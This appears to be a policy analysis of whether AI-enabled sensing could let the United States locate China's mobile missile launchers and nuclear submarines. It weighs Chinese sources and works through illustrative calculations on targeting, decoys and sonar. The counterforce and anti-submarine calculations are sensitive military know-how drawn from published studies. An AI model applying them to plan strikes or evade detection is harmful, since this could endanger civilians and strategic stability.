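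Fiona Cunningham, whose work with Fravel describes assured retaliation, has interviewed Chinese specialists for years. In ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, she said that open sources cannot reveal China's actual war plans or what its leaders were thinking when they made particular choices. She also said that there is no useful doctrinal evidence on nuclear planning from the past two decades. Chinese authors' worries about AI all date from that period.

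In *PLA Daily*, an editorial carries more weight than a signed essay. The 2021 warning about drone swarms had three named authors, so it shows that the editors accepted the argument, but not that commanders had adopted it. Articles in military journals usually carry even less weight. In a discussion of Chinese writing on cyber war, the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warned that "charlatans and self-promoters abound" and that PLA officers often speak only for themselves.

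Civilian experts may be even further from decisions. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, which is based partly on private conversations, Zhao (2024) found that Xi's centralisation of power and stricter secrecy had pushed them aside. Many nuclear policy experts did not know about the build-up until foreign researchers revealed it. Some general security experts then dismissed the reports of new silo fields as Western disinformation. When a few senior civilian specialists questioned the investment in silos, the military's view prevailed. Civilian experts whose articles are used to explain government policy may therefore have been guessing too.

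Unofficial dialogues allow Americans to ask what an author meant. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Chinese team, for example, produced a joint paper on cyber threats to nuclear command and control. But Zhao notes that these meetings increasingly need Beijing's approval. Participants may therefore stay closer to official positions, so their statements may reveal more about what the government will tolerate and less about what they privately believe.

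### A quotation out of context

The 2024 New York Times article about Xi's speech also shows how much can depend on a few translated sentences. The newspaper drew on dozens of PLA reports and studies and reported that Chinese strategists saw nuclear weapons as a potential "sword" as well as a shield. It quoted two sentences about strategic deterrence from a 2021 article by Chen Jiaqi. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, consulted Chen's original article.

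Chen had been working with graduate students at a National Defense University school that was once the PLA's logistics institute. Kulacki searched for his name in the overseas edition of China's main publications database and found only one article on military affairs, the one the newspaper had quoted. The two-page article appeared in a magazine called *Defense Industry Conversion in China*, next to an article about monitoring temperature and humidity in ordnance stores.

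Chen was writing about new military technology, including drones and robot dogs, and mentioned nuclear weapons only in passing. He opened the paragraph in question by calling strategic deterrence a foundation for China's peaceful development, and he used "strategic deterrent" for both nuclear weapons and weapons based on new technologies. In context, the two sentences read as a general appeal to keep developing weapons, and Chen had no obvious role in nuclear policy.

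The Union of Concerned Scientists takes a side in this argument, since it wants Washington to avoid a hasty nuclear expansion. But anyone with access to the database can repeat Kulacki's checks, and they seem to rule out Chen as evidence of a new strategy. The newspaper's broader claim could still be right on other grounds. Zhao, working from leaders' statements and military textbooks, also concludes that Xi wants nuclear weapons to serve political purposes beyond deterring a nuclear attack.

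A colleague from China's nuclear weapons laboratory once told Kulacki, "People who know don't publish, and people who publish don't know." That is too sweeping, since insiders wrote the *Science of Military Strategy*, but it is still a useful warning for readers of the newspaper's 2026 review of writing on AI. The two researchers who wrote about decisions in 90 seconds work at the Academy of Military Science, so they are probably closer to doctrine than Chen was. But their article has much less standing than a textbook the academy issues in its own name.

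### Borrowing, signalling and alarm

More than 100 Chinese studies would be stronger evidence if their authors had reached their conclusions independently. Saalman finds that Chinese academic analyses of AI and nuclear weapons draw on Western writing and pay particular attention to American systems. Cunningham found PLA journal articles on military AI that cited Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later served in the Pentagon. Ding and Jiang took much of their technical evidence from American publications. Some of the Chinese writers who express this fear may be repeating what they read in the American debate.

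Chinese writers' borrowing from American sources weakens their articles as evidence of American capabilities more than as evidence of Chinese fears. A writer who repeats an exaggerated American claim adds no evidence that the technology works, but may sincerely believe the claim. Chinese writers would also naturally turn to American sources. Cunningham notes that the United States publishes a great deal about its military, which the PLA studies both as a likely opponent and as a model. *China's Nuclear Strategy (3)* (Asano 2024) also describes Chinese researchers as extremely interested in American nuclear forces and command systems.

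Chinese authors may also want Americans to read their work. Beijing would benefit if Washington restrained its military AI or accepted China's build-up as a defensive response. Deterrence also requires some publicity, because an adversary has to know something about a force to fear it. But most of this literature is in Chinese, and armies need such writing for internal teaching and debate. The people who wrote the *Science of Military Strategy* told Kulacki that they had not considered its effect on foreign readers. They might say this even if it were untrue, though the book's unexplained "can" would have been a clumsy way to send Americans a message.

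The white paper is also evidence against a coordinated campaign. If Beijing wanted to tell Washington that AI endangered China's deterrent, it could have said so plainly in an official document with an English translation, as it did for Golden Dome. The omission makes the academic articles look more like a genuine debate among specialists, but it also leaves it unclear whether they influence the leadership.

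Chinese authors may also exaggerate the danger, since a new threat can justify a research grant or a weapons programme. Zhao describes stronger political incentives under Xi for experts to criticise foreign powers and for military strategists to advocate the larger arsenal they know he favours. Yet Chinese journals have also published authors who thought AI would leave nuclear deterrence largely intact. In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University warned that American AI might track mobile launchers, but argued that the resulting instability was "not completely unsolvable".

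But those examples come from 2018 and 2020, and Zhao reports that doubters of the silo programme eventually fell silent. If sceptics of the AI threat have also become quieter, the recent literature will make Chinese experts look more united than they are. Exaggerated warnings could still influence policy, because leaders who already want more weapons may welcome a reason to build them.

### What would count as stronger evidence

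Better evidence would come from people with access to decisions, or from PLA choices that required money or effort. It would also have to distinguish fear of AI from fear of accurate missiles, missile defence and the other threats China already faced.

Cunningham says that other scholars have found evidence of China's Rocket Force practising launch on warning. This suggests that the PLA takes the threat of a disarming strike seriously, but it would have reason to practise whether an enemy found its missiles with AI or by older methods. More specific evidence of concern about AI would be an exercise in which launcher crews tried to evade automated detection by satellites, or a series of procurement notices for decoys or camouflage that had to fool image-recognition software. A single notice might reflect only one laboratory's research interests.

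A change in doctrine would be stronger evidence still, particularly if a new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* gave AI-enabled sensing as a reason to move launchers differently or fire them sooner. Private statements could also help if they were consistent over several years. Between 2014 and 2016, some of the Chinese experts Cunningham interviewed began to question whether launch on warning would violate no first use. A similar change in views on AI would mean most if it came from officers who plan nuclear operations. Many civilian experts learned about the silos from foreigners, so one such officer could be a better source than many scholars with the same worry.

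## Could AI-enabled sensing find China's mobile missiles?

Chinese specialists may sincerely fear American AI and still misjudge what it can do. The danger to China's road-mobile missiles depends heavily on where the launchers are when an attack begins. In peacetime they mostly sit in garrisons, which an attacker can find without AI. Once crews disperse and hide them, an attacker would struggle to find them all. AI can speed up parts of that search, but the search also depends on satellites, weather, terrain and weapons.

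### From detection to strike

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, track it without a break, and strike it before it moves away or fires. A failure at any step can save the launcher. AI helps unevenly:

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searching images and radar data for vehicles | Gaps between satellite passes; darkness and cloud for cameras; hills, trees and tunnels |
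| Identify | Telling a launcher from an ordinary lorry; combining different kinds of data | Poor images, decoys, few real examples to learn from |
| Track | Predicting routes; recognising a vehicle that reappears after a gap | Blocked lines of sight, heavy traffic, too few satellites |
| Strike | Matching weapons to targets | Flight time, range, number of weapons, the president's decision |

AI probably helps most with identification, because satellites and drones collect far more images than people can examine. For this reason, the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video using machine learning. Chinese writers often cite the project. By 2025 American commands were using a much broader successor, the Maven Smart System, to combine data from many sensors and help choose targets. But such software can only analyse what the sensors collect, and a launcher inside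 a mountain doesn't appear in the data.

The time between detecting a launcher and hitting it also matters. Suppose a satellite detects a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, and a missile arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was detected. That area is about 1,260 square kilometres, slightly more than the land area of Hong Kong. A launcher that must stay on roads has fewer places to go, but the attacker still has to cover all of those roads.

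Faster decisions would shrink the circle in which the launcher could be. A missile from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive, according to *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007). If Washington took 30 minutes to decide, the launcher could be anywhere in about 2,700 square kilometres by the time the missile arrived. With the 90-second decision that the two PLA researchers described, the area would be about 335 square kilometres. Even an instant decision would leave about 270 square kilometres to cover.

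Identification is difficult partly because launchers are rare. Suppose software that classifies vehicles is 99% accurate on both launchers and other vehicles, and it searches 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It would correctly flag 99 launchers, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900 vehicles, producing 999 false alarms. Only about one in eleven flagged vehicles would be a launcher, so an attacker that fired at every flagged vehicle would waste most of its weapons.

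If a second, different sensor examined all 1,098 flagged vehicles with the same accuracy, about 98 launchers and ten false alarms would remain. AI could be very useful for this cross-checking because it can compare photographs, radar images and intercepted radio signals much faster than people can. But the calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a good decoy might fool both. The attacker would also have missed two launchers, plus any in tunnels, which were never among the 100,000 vehicles.

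### Hitting a launcher whose position is known

Li divided the question of whether China's mobile missiles would survive a US attack into two problems. He first assumed that the United States knew where every launcher was when it attacked, and calculated how many warheads it would need to destroy a launcher that kept moving.

In his model, a 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within 2.875 kilometres, so it covers 5.75 kilometres of road. China had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of territory. If R is the distance in kilometres that a launcher can drive during the missile's 14-minute flight, then:

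warheads per launcher = (0.17 × π × R²) ÷ 5.75

If the launchers move at 20 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs about two warheads for each one, or four where the road network is so dense that the warheads have to cover the whole area. At 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 8 to 16, depending on the road network. At 90, which Li considered technically challenging for such a heavy vehicle, it needs 40 to 80.

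Li assumed that China would have 20 of these launchers. Several hundred American warheads would have a strong chance of destroying them all, and the United States could easily spare that many. He concluded that mobility alone would not give China a credible deterrent, because the launchers would also have to avoid being found.

China now has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. By Li's figures, destroying all of them would take roughly 260 to 530 warheads if they drove at 20 kilometres an hour, and 1,060 to 2,110 if they drove at 40. The United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed, and it would want to keep many of them to deter Russia. Some of its warheads are more powerful than the one in Li's example and would cover more road. Even so, an attack on moving launchers would take far more warheads now than in 2007.

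This gives more weight to the size of China's force than Li and Wu did in 2024. They argued that China had little chance of saturating an American first strike, even if either country changed its number of warheads by half. They thought the survival of China's force depended much more on what American intelligence could find. That remains true of launchers in garrisons or known hiding places, where an attacker may need only one or two warheads per launcher. Launchers already on the road also get some protection from their numbers and speed.

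### Following a launcher from space

Li's other question was whether the United States could follow a launcher to a new hiding place. Satellite cameras cannot do so reliably because darkness and cloud interrupt them, but radar works in both. Aircraft can carry suitable radars, and Li and Wu consider that technology more mature, but the aircraft might have to enter China's airspace and face its air defences. Radar satellites avoid this problem.

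Radar that tracks moving ground targets uses the Doppler effect. A vehicle moving towards or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the reflected signal, so the system can filter out the unchanged reflections from the ground and keep those from moving vehicles. Li modelled a constellation of 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, based on American plans of the time. Each could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over.

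He found several ways for a launcher to escape:

- **Blocked views.** On a street with three-storey buildings beside it, a satellite would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. A steep hillside offered similar protection, and trees lining both sides of a road hid it almost completely.
- **Turns.** A launcher moving at right angles to the radar's line of sight produces almost no Doppler signal. It could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds, and almost every turn creates such a moment. At a busy junction, the radar might not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.
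- **Radar stealth.** Flat panels around the launcher could deflect radar signals away from the satellite. Reducing the launcher's apparent size on radar from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites required from 21 to 50. Reducing it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200.

AI would help most at a busy junction, where software could compare the size, speed and likely route of each vehicle and make a good guess about which one was the launcher. It could also estimate where a launcher would emerge from behind a hill. But it could not recover a signal that never reached the satellite, and a launcher that stopped under cover might not emerge at all.

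Even with better software, defeating stealth panels would require more satellites or stronger radars. Li thought 200 satellites would be too costly. That objection is weaker now that launches are cheaper and companies operate constellations of thousands of communications satellites, although a powerful radar satellite is harder to build than a small communications one.

Li concluded that neither country could be completely confident. He also warned that American claims of success could be dangerous even if false. If Chinese leaders believed the United States could track their missiles continuously, they might move the missiles with warheads attached, which would increase the risk of accidents.

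### The American satellite programmes

The United States has tried to build this kind of system since 1998. The first programme, Discoverer II, called for 24 satellites that could follow important mobile targets "from birth-to-death". Congress ended it in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule, but a new space radar programme followed. In an article summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), the Chinese specialists Li Bin and Nie Hongyi included space-based radar among the American moves they saw as threatening China's deterrent.

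The idea has since moved much closer to deployment. In August 2025 the US Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving ground targets within a year (Albon, 2025, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*). In July 2026 the nominee to lead the service named tracking moving targets as one of his top priorities (Via Satellite, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). By September the service was preparing its first squadron for this kind of space surveillance ahead of new launches (Aviation Week, *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*).

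A separate programme aims to track aircraft from space. In July 2026 the Space Force expected it to provide an initial regional capability within two years, according to Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years*. Progress in tracking aircraft is only weak evidence that mobile launchers could be tracked, because launchers, unlike aircraft, can drive under trees or stop in tunnels.

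Chinese planners therefore have a real programme to worry about, and it has advanced since Li and Wu described it in 2024. But a satellite that can detect moving vehicles may still lose track of a particular one in hills or traffic. The public milestones do not show that the United States can follow individual launchers for hours, let alone more than a hundred at once.

### What earlier studies concluded

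*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces have become easier to destroy. It argues that countries have long protected their weapons by hardening or hiding them, but that more accurate missiles now threaten hardened weapons and better remote sensing threatens hidden ones. American-led forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. A quarter of a century later, the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors.

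Their evidence is a good reason not to treat the failed Scud hunt as proof that mobile missiles are safe. But their detailed example of hunting launchers is about North Korea, which is far smaller than China. The United States can watch North Korea from aircraft outside its borders much more easily than it can watch China's interior.

Later writers were more cautious about AI. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* after holding workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. The participants disagreed about whether AI would become good enough to track mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn argued that an adversary's beliefs about AI could matter at least as much as what the technology could do. Chinese planners can't inspect American military software, so they may have to prepare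 for capabilities that the United States doesn't have.

A year later, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that machine learning could in principle sift large amounts of data to find and track launchers. They cautioned that a disarming strike would need the results in real time. AI has improved enormously since then, so their doubts about its ability to analyze the data are less persuasive. But an attacker would still need fresh observations of every target at roughly the same time.

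More recent work has tried to estimate how many launchers would survive. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies Wu's 2020 model to China's force in 2025 and a possible force in 2035. In the model, China moves its mobile missiles to underground sites when a crisis begins, and American sensors have several opportunities to detect them.

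Very few mobile missiles would survive a peacetime attack that caught them in their garrisons. Many more would survive if the force were on high alert. But if American sensing keeps improving, even a considerably larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s could be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. At 425 kilotons each, those warheads could still devastate American cities, but supporters of stronger missile defence might hope to intercept an attack of that size.

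These results depend on detection probabilities taken from Wu's earlier study. The model can therefore show how many launchers would survive if American sensors reached a certain standard, but it cannot show whether they will. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of better satellites or other intelligence.

The CSIS author still considers a disarming attack on China very difficult. If Washington kept half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, a nuclear attack on China would use too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could replace some of those warheads, but American forces might already have used up their stocks in a war with China, and the missiles might not reach targets deep inland. Drones and aircraft could wait over an area for launchers to appear only if the United States controlled the air, and it could not count on that.

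A 2026 essay by the blogger pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes the strongest claims for AI. It considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, since most targets would be in known places. It argues that even if the defender had already dispersed its launchers, radar satellites and AI image analysis could locate most of them, although tunnels and decoys would hinder the search. The essay estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build the necessary forces in two to five years.

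On this account, AI helps mainly by making satellites, interceptors and other weapons much cheaper to design and produce. That is plausible, and it could matter more than better image recognition. The essay assumes that AI will automate most programming by the mid-2030s, which already looks slow in late 2026. But factories and engineers still have to build, test and launch satellites. The essay also says that physical experiments would eventually limit the speed of AI-assisted research. Its estimate of two to five years is a judgement about a hypothetical project and isn't based on a model comparable to Li's or Wu's.

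The studies disagree less about garrisons than about dispersed launchers. An attacker could probably destroy most of China's mobile missiles if they stayed at their bases, with or without AI. China therefore needs enough warning to move them, and leaders willing to do so in a crisis, when Washington might see the movement as preparation for an attack. Kristensen and colleagues expect that China would have time. If they are right, the attacker's main problem would be finding dispersed launchers, which is harder than striking bases.

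### What happened to Iran's launchers

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 showed that a modern military can do much better than the coalition did against Iraq's Scuds. Iran fired about 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in the next waves. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

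The CSIS analysis attributes this success to years of preparation. Israel had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled in attack drones, which it used alongside precision strikes from outside. AI may have helped Israeli analysts, but the campaign is better evidence for the value of spies and access than for AI-enabled sensing. By Israel's own count, about two thirds of the launchers were left intact. A conventional campaign can succeed by reducing the number of missiles an enemy fires each day, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to eliminate a far larger share of the launchers.

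The larger war that began in early 2026 was a harder test for the attackers. In March Israel said it had destroyed or disabled around 60% of Iran's estimated 470 launchers, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. After more than a month of bombing, American intelligence judged that about half remained intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25%. Sources in CNN's report on these figures said Israel did not count launchers trapped in caves and tunnels. A Pentagon spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong".

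By May, US intelligence had raised its estimate, assessing that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran had also regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile storage and launch sites. The estimate may have risen because Iranian crews dug out and repaired launchers, or because analysts revised their earlier counts. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that Iran's deep, redundant tunnels had made the bomb damage nearly impossible to assess fully.

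An attacker that can't tell how many launchers it has destroyed can't safely assume it has disarmed its enemy. Chinese audiences have heard part of this argument from the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which reported that tunnels and caves had helped preserve Iran's launchers.

China would be a much harder target than Iran. It is about six times as large, has far stronger air defences, and could put missile bases well beyond the reach of many conventional weapons. The United States and Israel bombed Iran for weeks, but a first strike on China would have to destroy nearly every launcher before crews could fire.

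In one respect, however, China's launchers could be more vulnerable than Iran's. The United States could use nuclear weapons against them. A 100-kiloton warhead can destroy a launcher from almost three kilometres away, so the attacker would not need to know its location as precisely. Nuclear explosions could also collapse tunnel entrances, and fallout would make it dangerous for crews to dig their way out.

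Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers suggests that launchers in garrisons may be at risk. Ukrainian agents spent 18 months preparing Operation Spider Web, hid small drones in cargo trucks and struck about 40 aircraft at Russian bases. A similar operation might damage Chinese launchers before they dispersed. But the bombers were large, unprotected targets in known places, so the attack offers little evidence that drones could find launchers hidden across China.

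### Tunnels, decoys and attempts to fool the software

Tunnels are China's best protection against AI-enabled sensing because they hide launchers from cameras and radar. But satellites may find their entrances, and a launcher usually has to come out to fire. According to the CSIS analysis, the United States has shown it can use conventional weapons to attack deeply buried sites or block access to them. This would be harder if a tunnel had several entrances, especially if the attacker did not know where they all were.

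Under the strategy Cunningham and Fravel describe, China can retaliate at a time of its choosing, so missiles trapped in a blocked tunnel for a few weeks might still deter an attack if their crews, warheads and communications also survived. But this would do little to reassure Chinese planners if American missile defences had time to prepare for the few missiles that eventually emerged.

Decoys would make real launchers harder to identify. In the earlier example, adding 900 convincing decoys to the 100 launchers would produce about 891 more false alarms, and the second sensor would not remove most of them. If each apparent launcher required even two warheads, the attacker would need about 2,000. Good decoys would have to resemble launchers in radar and infrared data as well as in photographs, and crews would have to drive and guard them like real launchers. Li thought China might already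 have used vehicles with dummy payloads in exercises, and he reported that its launchers used camouflage nets to distort their infrared signals.

An opponent can also deceive AI more directly. Horowitz and his colleagues described how a neural network can confidently misidentify carefully altered inputs. They wrote in 2019 that training could reduce this weakness but that nobody knew how to eliminate it. Someone who gained access to the training data could also "poison" it so that the network learned to make mistakes.

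A deception that works against one AI model may fail against another, particularly if the attacker combines several sensors. China can test its camouflage against its own AI, but it can't be sure how American systems would respond. The United States also can't be sure that a system that performs well in tests isn't being deceived in the field. Both sides will keep adapting. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as evolving together.

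This uncertainty helps deter a first strike, but it may frighten Chinese planners, who cannot verify that their decoys and hiding places work.

AI could be most useful to the United States long before a crisis. Software could analyse years of satellite images and signals to identify which tunnels a brigade uses, when it trains and how its support vehicles move. This analysis would not have to be finished within minutes, and any patterns it found would reduce the area American sensors had to search later. China could respond by changing its routines and moving launchers in bad weather. Li recommended relocating a few missiles at a time in peacetime, under cloud and without their warheads. Small vehicles would deliver the warheads only when needed. Those deliveries would give American analysts another pattern to look for, but a small vehicle is much easier to mistake for ordinary traffic than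 an 18-metre missile launcher is.

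## Could AI-enabled sensing find China's submarines?

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so the cameras and radars used to find launchers on land cannot detect a submarine in deep water. Submarines should therefore be the best protection against better sensing, but they protect China less than they protect the United States. China has fewer submarines, and its submarines are noisier and must pass through monitored straits to reach the open ocean.

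### Few boats, much noise and narrow exits

Chinese naval leaders once expected submarines to make up for vulnerable missiles on land. In *Tides of Change*, a Carnegie Endowment study of China's ballistic missile submarines, Zhao (2018) judged Beijing's goal for them limited and defensive. He quotes an estimate by Admiral Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of China's top military body until 1998, that fewer than 10% of land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike. In 2011, other Chinese naval experts still put the survival rate for land-based and airborne weapons at 5–10%. But that same year, Wu found the Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. So years before they worried about AI, Chinese specialists were already divided over whether the submarines would survive.

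China needs at least four nuclear-armed submarines to have one always available, because the others are in maintenance, in training or in transit, as Zhao (2018) explains in *China Wants More Nuclear-Armed Submarines. Should Everyone Be Worried?* By that rule, it needs eight to keep two at sea. It has six Type 094s in service and has launched two more, according to International Institute for Strategic Studies analysts cited by Breaking Defense (2026). The two at sea would carry 24 missiles in total, and an attacker would have to find only those two submarines, compared with more than a hundred mobile launchers on land.

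The rest would be in port, where a satellite can photograph them. On 8 March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could account for the whole fleet in satellite images, with four boats at Longpo, the base on Hainan Island, and two at a shipyard in the north. But an empty pier doesn't prove that a submarine has sailed, because Longpo has a tunnel into the mountainside. Images from 2025 and 2026 show Type 094s entering or leaving it three times. Some American officials told Kristensen and his colleagues that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed it.

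Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094s were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian missile submarines. The later boats are probably quieter.

Geography makes the noise more dangerous. To reach the open Pacific, a submarine from Hainan would normally pass through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, and one from a northern base might use the Miyako Strait, in Japan's south-western islands. Chinascope describes both straits as dense with sensors. The United States and its allies also track Chinese submarines with ships and P-8 patrol aircraft, according to *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*, a Reuters analysis published in The Jerusalem Post. American submarines, by contrast, can reach the open ocean without passing an adversary's coast.

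### How far the missile flies

A submarine whose missiles can reach the United States from home waters does not need to pass through the straits. It can stay in a "bastion", a stretch of sea that its own navy and air force defend. The approximate distances below show how much the choice of waters matters.

| Target | From the Bohai Sea, northern China | From the waters off Hainan |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 8,600 km | 11,100 km |
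| Los Angeles | 10,000 km | 12,300 km |
| Washington, DC | 11,200 km | 13,600 km |

China's older submarine missile, the JL-2, flies about 7,200 kilometres and cannot reach any of these cities from either place. Kristensen and colleagues give its successor, the JL-3, a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. At that range, a submarine in the Bohai Sea could hit Seattle, and Los Angeles would be at the edge of its reach. Asia Society gives a range of 10,000–13,000 kilometres. At the upper figure, a submarine off Hainan could hit the American west coast, and one in the Bohai Sea could hit Washington. Analysts who disagree about whether the JL-3 makes the bastion workable may be using different ranges.

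The Bohai Sea is less than 20 metres deep on average, which is hardly enough to cover a large submarine, so a boat hiding there would have to keep to the deeper parts. Since May 2025 a Type 094 has docked from time to time at Jianggezhuang, a northern base where none had appeared for almost a decade. The reason is unclear, but regular patrols from the north would bring more of the United States within range.

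A bastion also needs a lot of protection. Warships and aircraft usually accompany Chinese missile submarines in the South China Sea. Zhao expected China to need very large conventional forces to defend a bastion, and expected its neighbours to see those forces as a bid for regional dominance. The escorts can drive hunters away, but they may also reveal roughly where the submarines are.

### The test of July 2026

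On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. The navy called the launch routine annual training (China Military, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). The launch appears to be China's first publicly acknowledged long-range launch from a submarine since 1982 (Erickson, *China's Nuclear Submarine Development Quest*, 2026). China had tested such missiles between those launches, but fired them towards targets in its own west, often without announcing the tests (Liang, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, 2026).

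CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* estimated that the missile flew roughly 7,300 kilometres from the South China Sea. Two analysts in Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* thought it was most likely a JL-2, because the distance matches that missile's maximum range. A senior Taiwanese intelligence official also identified it as a JL-2. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, considered a JL-3 far more likely in Guo and Liang (2026), *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, in the state-run Global Times. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* reported that most observers also assumed it was a JL-3.

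If the missile was a JL-2, the test did not show that China can strike the continental United States from protected waters. Asia Society concludes that it did show this, even though it identifies the missile as a JL-2 and gives the JL-2 a range of at most 8,000 kilometres, which is too short even from the Bohai Sea. Warnings to ships and aircraft suggest that China had planned a second launch from the Bohai Sea but cancelled it. That launch would have been a better rehearsal for a strike on the American mainland.

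The submarine's identity is also in doubt. In October the state news agency Xinhua wrote that China's nuclear submarines "have now reached the third generation" and had launched a strategic missile. ChinaTechNews.com's *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) took this to mean that a third-generation boat fired the missile, but Xinhua may just have been listing two achievements of the submarine fleet. In July, Alex Luck, an analyst in Naval News, had ruled out the next missile submarine, the Type 096, because he saw no sign that China had launched a submarine of that type. A Type 094 remains more likely.

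Zhang Junshe, another Chinese commentator, told the Global Times that the test had validated an underwater launch and that such submarines are extremely hard to detect. The Taiwanese official said the submarine had been on the surface off Guangdong, but the official Chinese caption describes the missile bursting out of the water, which suggests the submarine was submerged. Either way, because China announced the launch beforehand, it is weak evidence of whether the submarine could have stayed hidden in wartime. In *What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?* (Wang, 2026), Tong Zhao said the test looked more like strategic signalling than technical experimentation.

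### How navies find submarines

Sound travels much farther underwater than light or radio, so navies mostly find submarines by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller. In simplified form:

signal margin = submarine's noise − loss on the way − background noise + gain from sensors and processing

All the terms are in decibels, a scale on which an increase of 10 means ten times the power and an increase of 20 means a hundred times. The listener detects the submarine when the margin passes a set threshold. Machine learning improves the last term, but it cannot make the submarine louder or its sound travel farther. It can pick a pump's faint, regular tone out of the noise of fishing boats and cargo ships, and monitor thousands of underwater microphones (hydrophones) at once.

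In deep, open water, sound power falls roughly with the square of distance. If better software can detect a signal half as strong as before, the detection distance grows by about 41%, and the area that one sensor covers doubles. But a submarine that is a hundred times louder can be heard ten times as far away, over a hundred times the area. The early Type 094s' noise therefore helps an American hunter much more than doubling the software's sensitivity would.

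Sound travels less predictably in coastal water, where it bounces between the surface and the seabed, and layers of different temperature can bend it away from a sensor. This often shortens detection distances, which favours the submarine. But machine learning has more room to help in the cluttered waters where China would keep its bastions, because older processing methods already work nearly as well as theory allows against steady, well-understood noise.

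Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. The sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the range in open water takes about sixteen times the power. The pulse also reveals the sender's position. In shallow seas, rocks, wrecks and shoals of fish produce misleading echoes. Software trained to tell these from a hull could spare crews many false alarms, but a ship or another sound source would still have to get close enough to the submarine to produce a detectable echo.

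AI may be particularly useful with hydrophones fixed to the seabed. They stay in one place for years, so software can learn the normal traffic and flag an unusual sound or one that matches an earlier recording of a submarine. A patrol aircraft can then investigate. This works well at a strait but would work far less well inside a Chinese bastion, because the United States would have to install and maintain the equipment there without China finding it.

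Magnetic detectors sense the small disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft usually have to pass within about a kilometre of the submarine, since the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance. If software removed enough interference to make a detector ten times as sensitive, its range would only slightly more than double. Magnetic detection would still be used mainly to confirm a submarine's position after another sensor had given a rough location.

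A moving submarine also disturbs the water around it, and radar or lasers might detect faint traces of its wake at the surface. Machine learning is well suited to finding such patterns, but it would need many confirmed examples, and currents, weather and ordinary ships can leave similar traces. A slow submarine in deep water leaves very little trace at the surface. Reliable wake detection from space would threaten submarines everywhere, because satellites could search whole oceans. No government has publicly shown that it can do this.

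### Could drones cover enough sea?

Chinese writers disagree most directly over uncrewed underwater vehicles. The University of International Relations scholar worried in December 2024 about China's few, weaker submarines, while the 2020 objection was that nobody could deploy enough drones. Jamestown reports the scholar's worry as a reason for research, which is a milder claim than that AI has already exposed the submarines.

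A rough calculation shows when each side has the better case. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, and the Luzon Strait is about 250 kilometres wide. The calculation assumes that each drone hears equally well in every direction and that no two drones cover the same water.

| Detection distance | Drones to cover the South China Sea | Drones in one line across a strait |
|---|---|---|
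| 5 km | 45,000 | 25 |
| 7 km (software twice as sensitive) | 22,000 | 18 |
| 50 km (submarine 100 times louder) | 450 | 3 |

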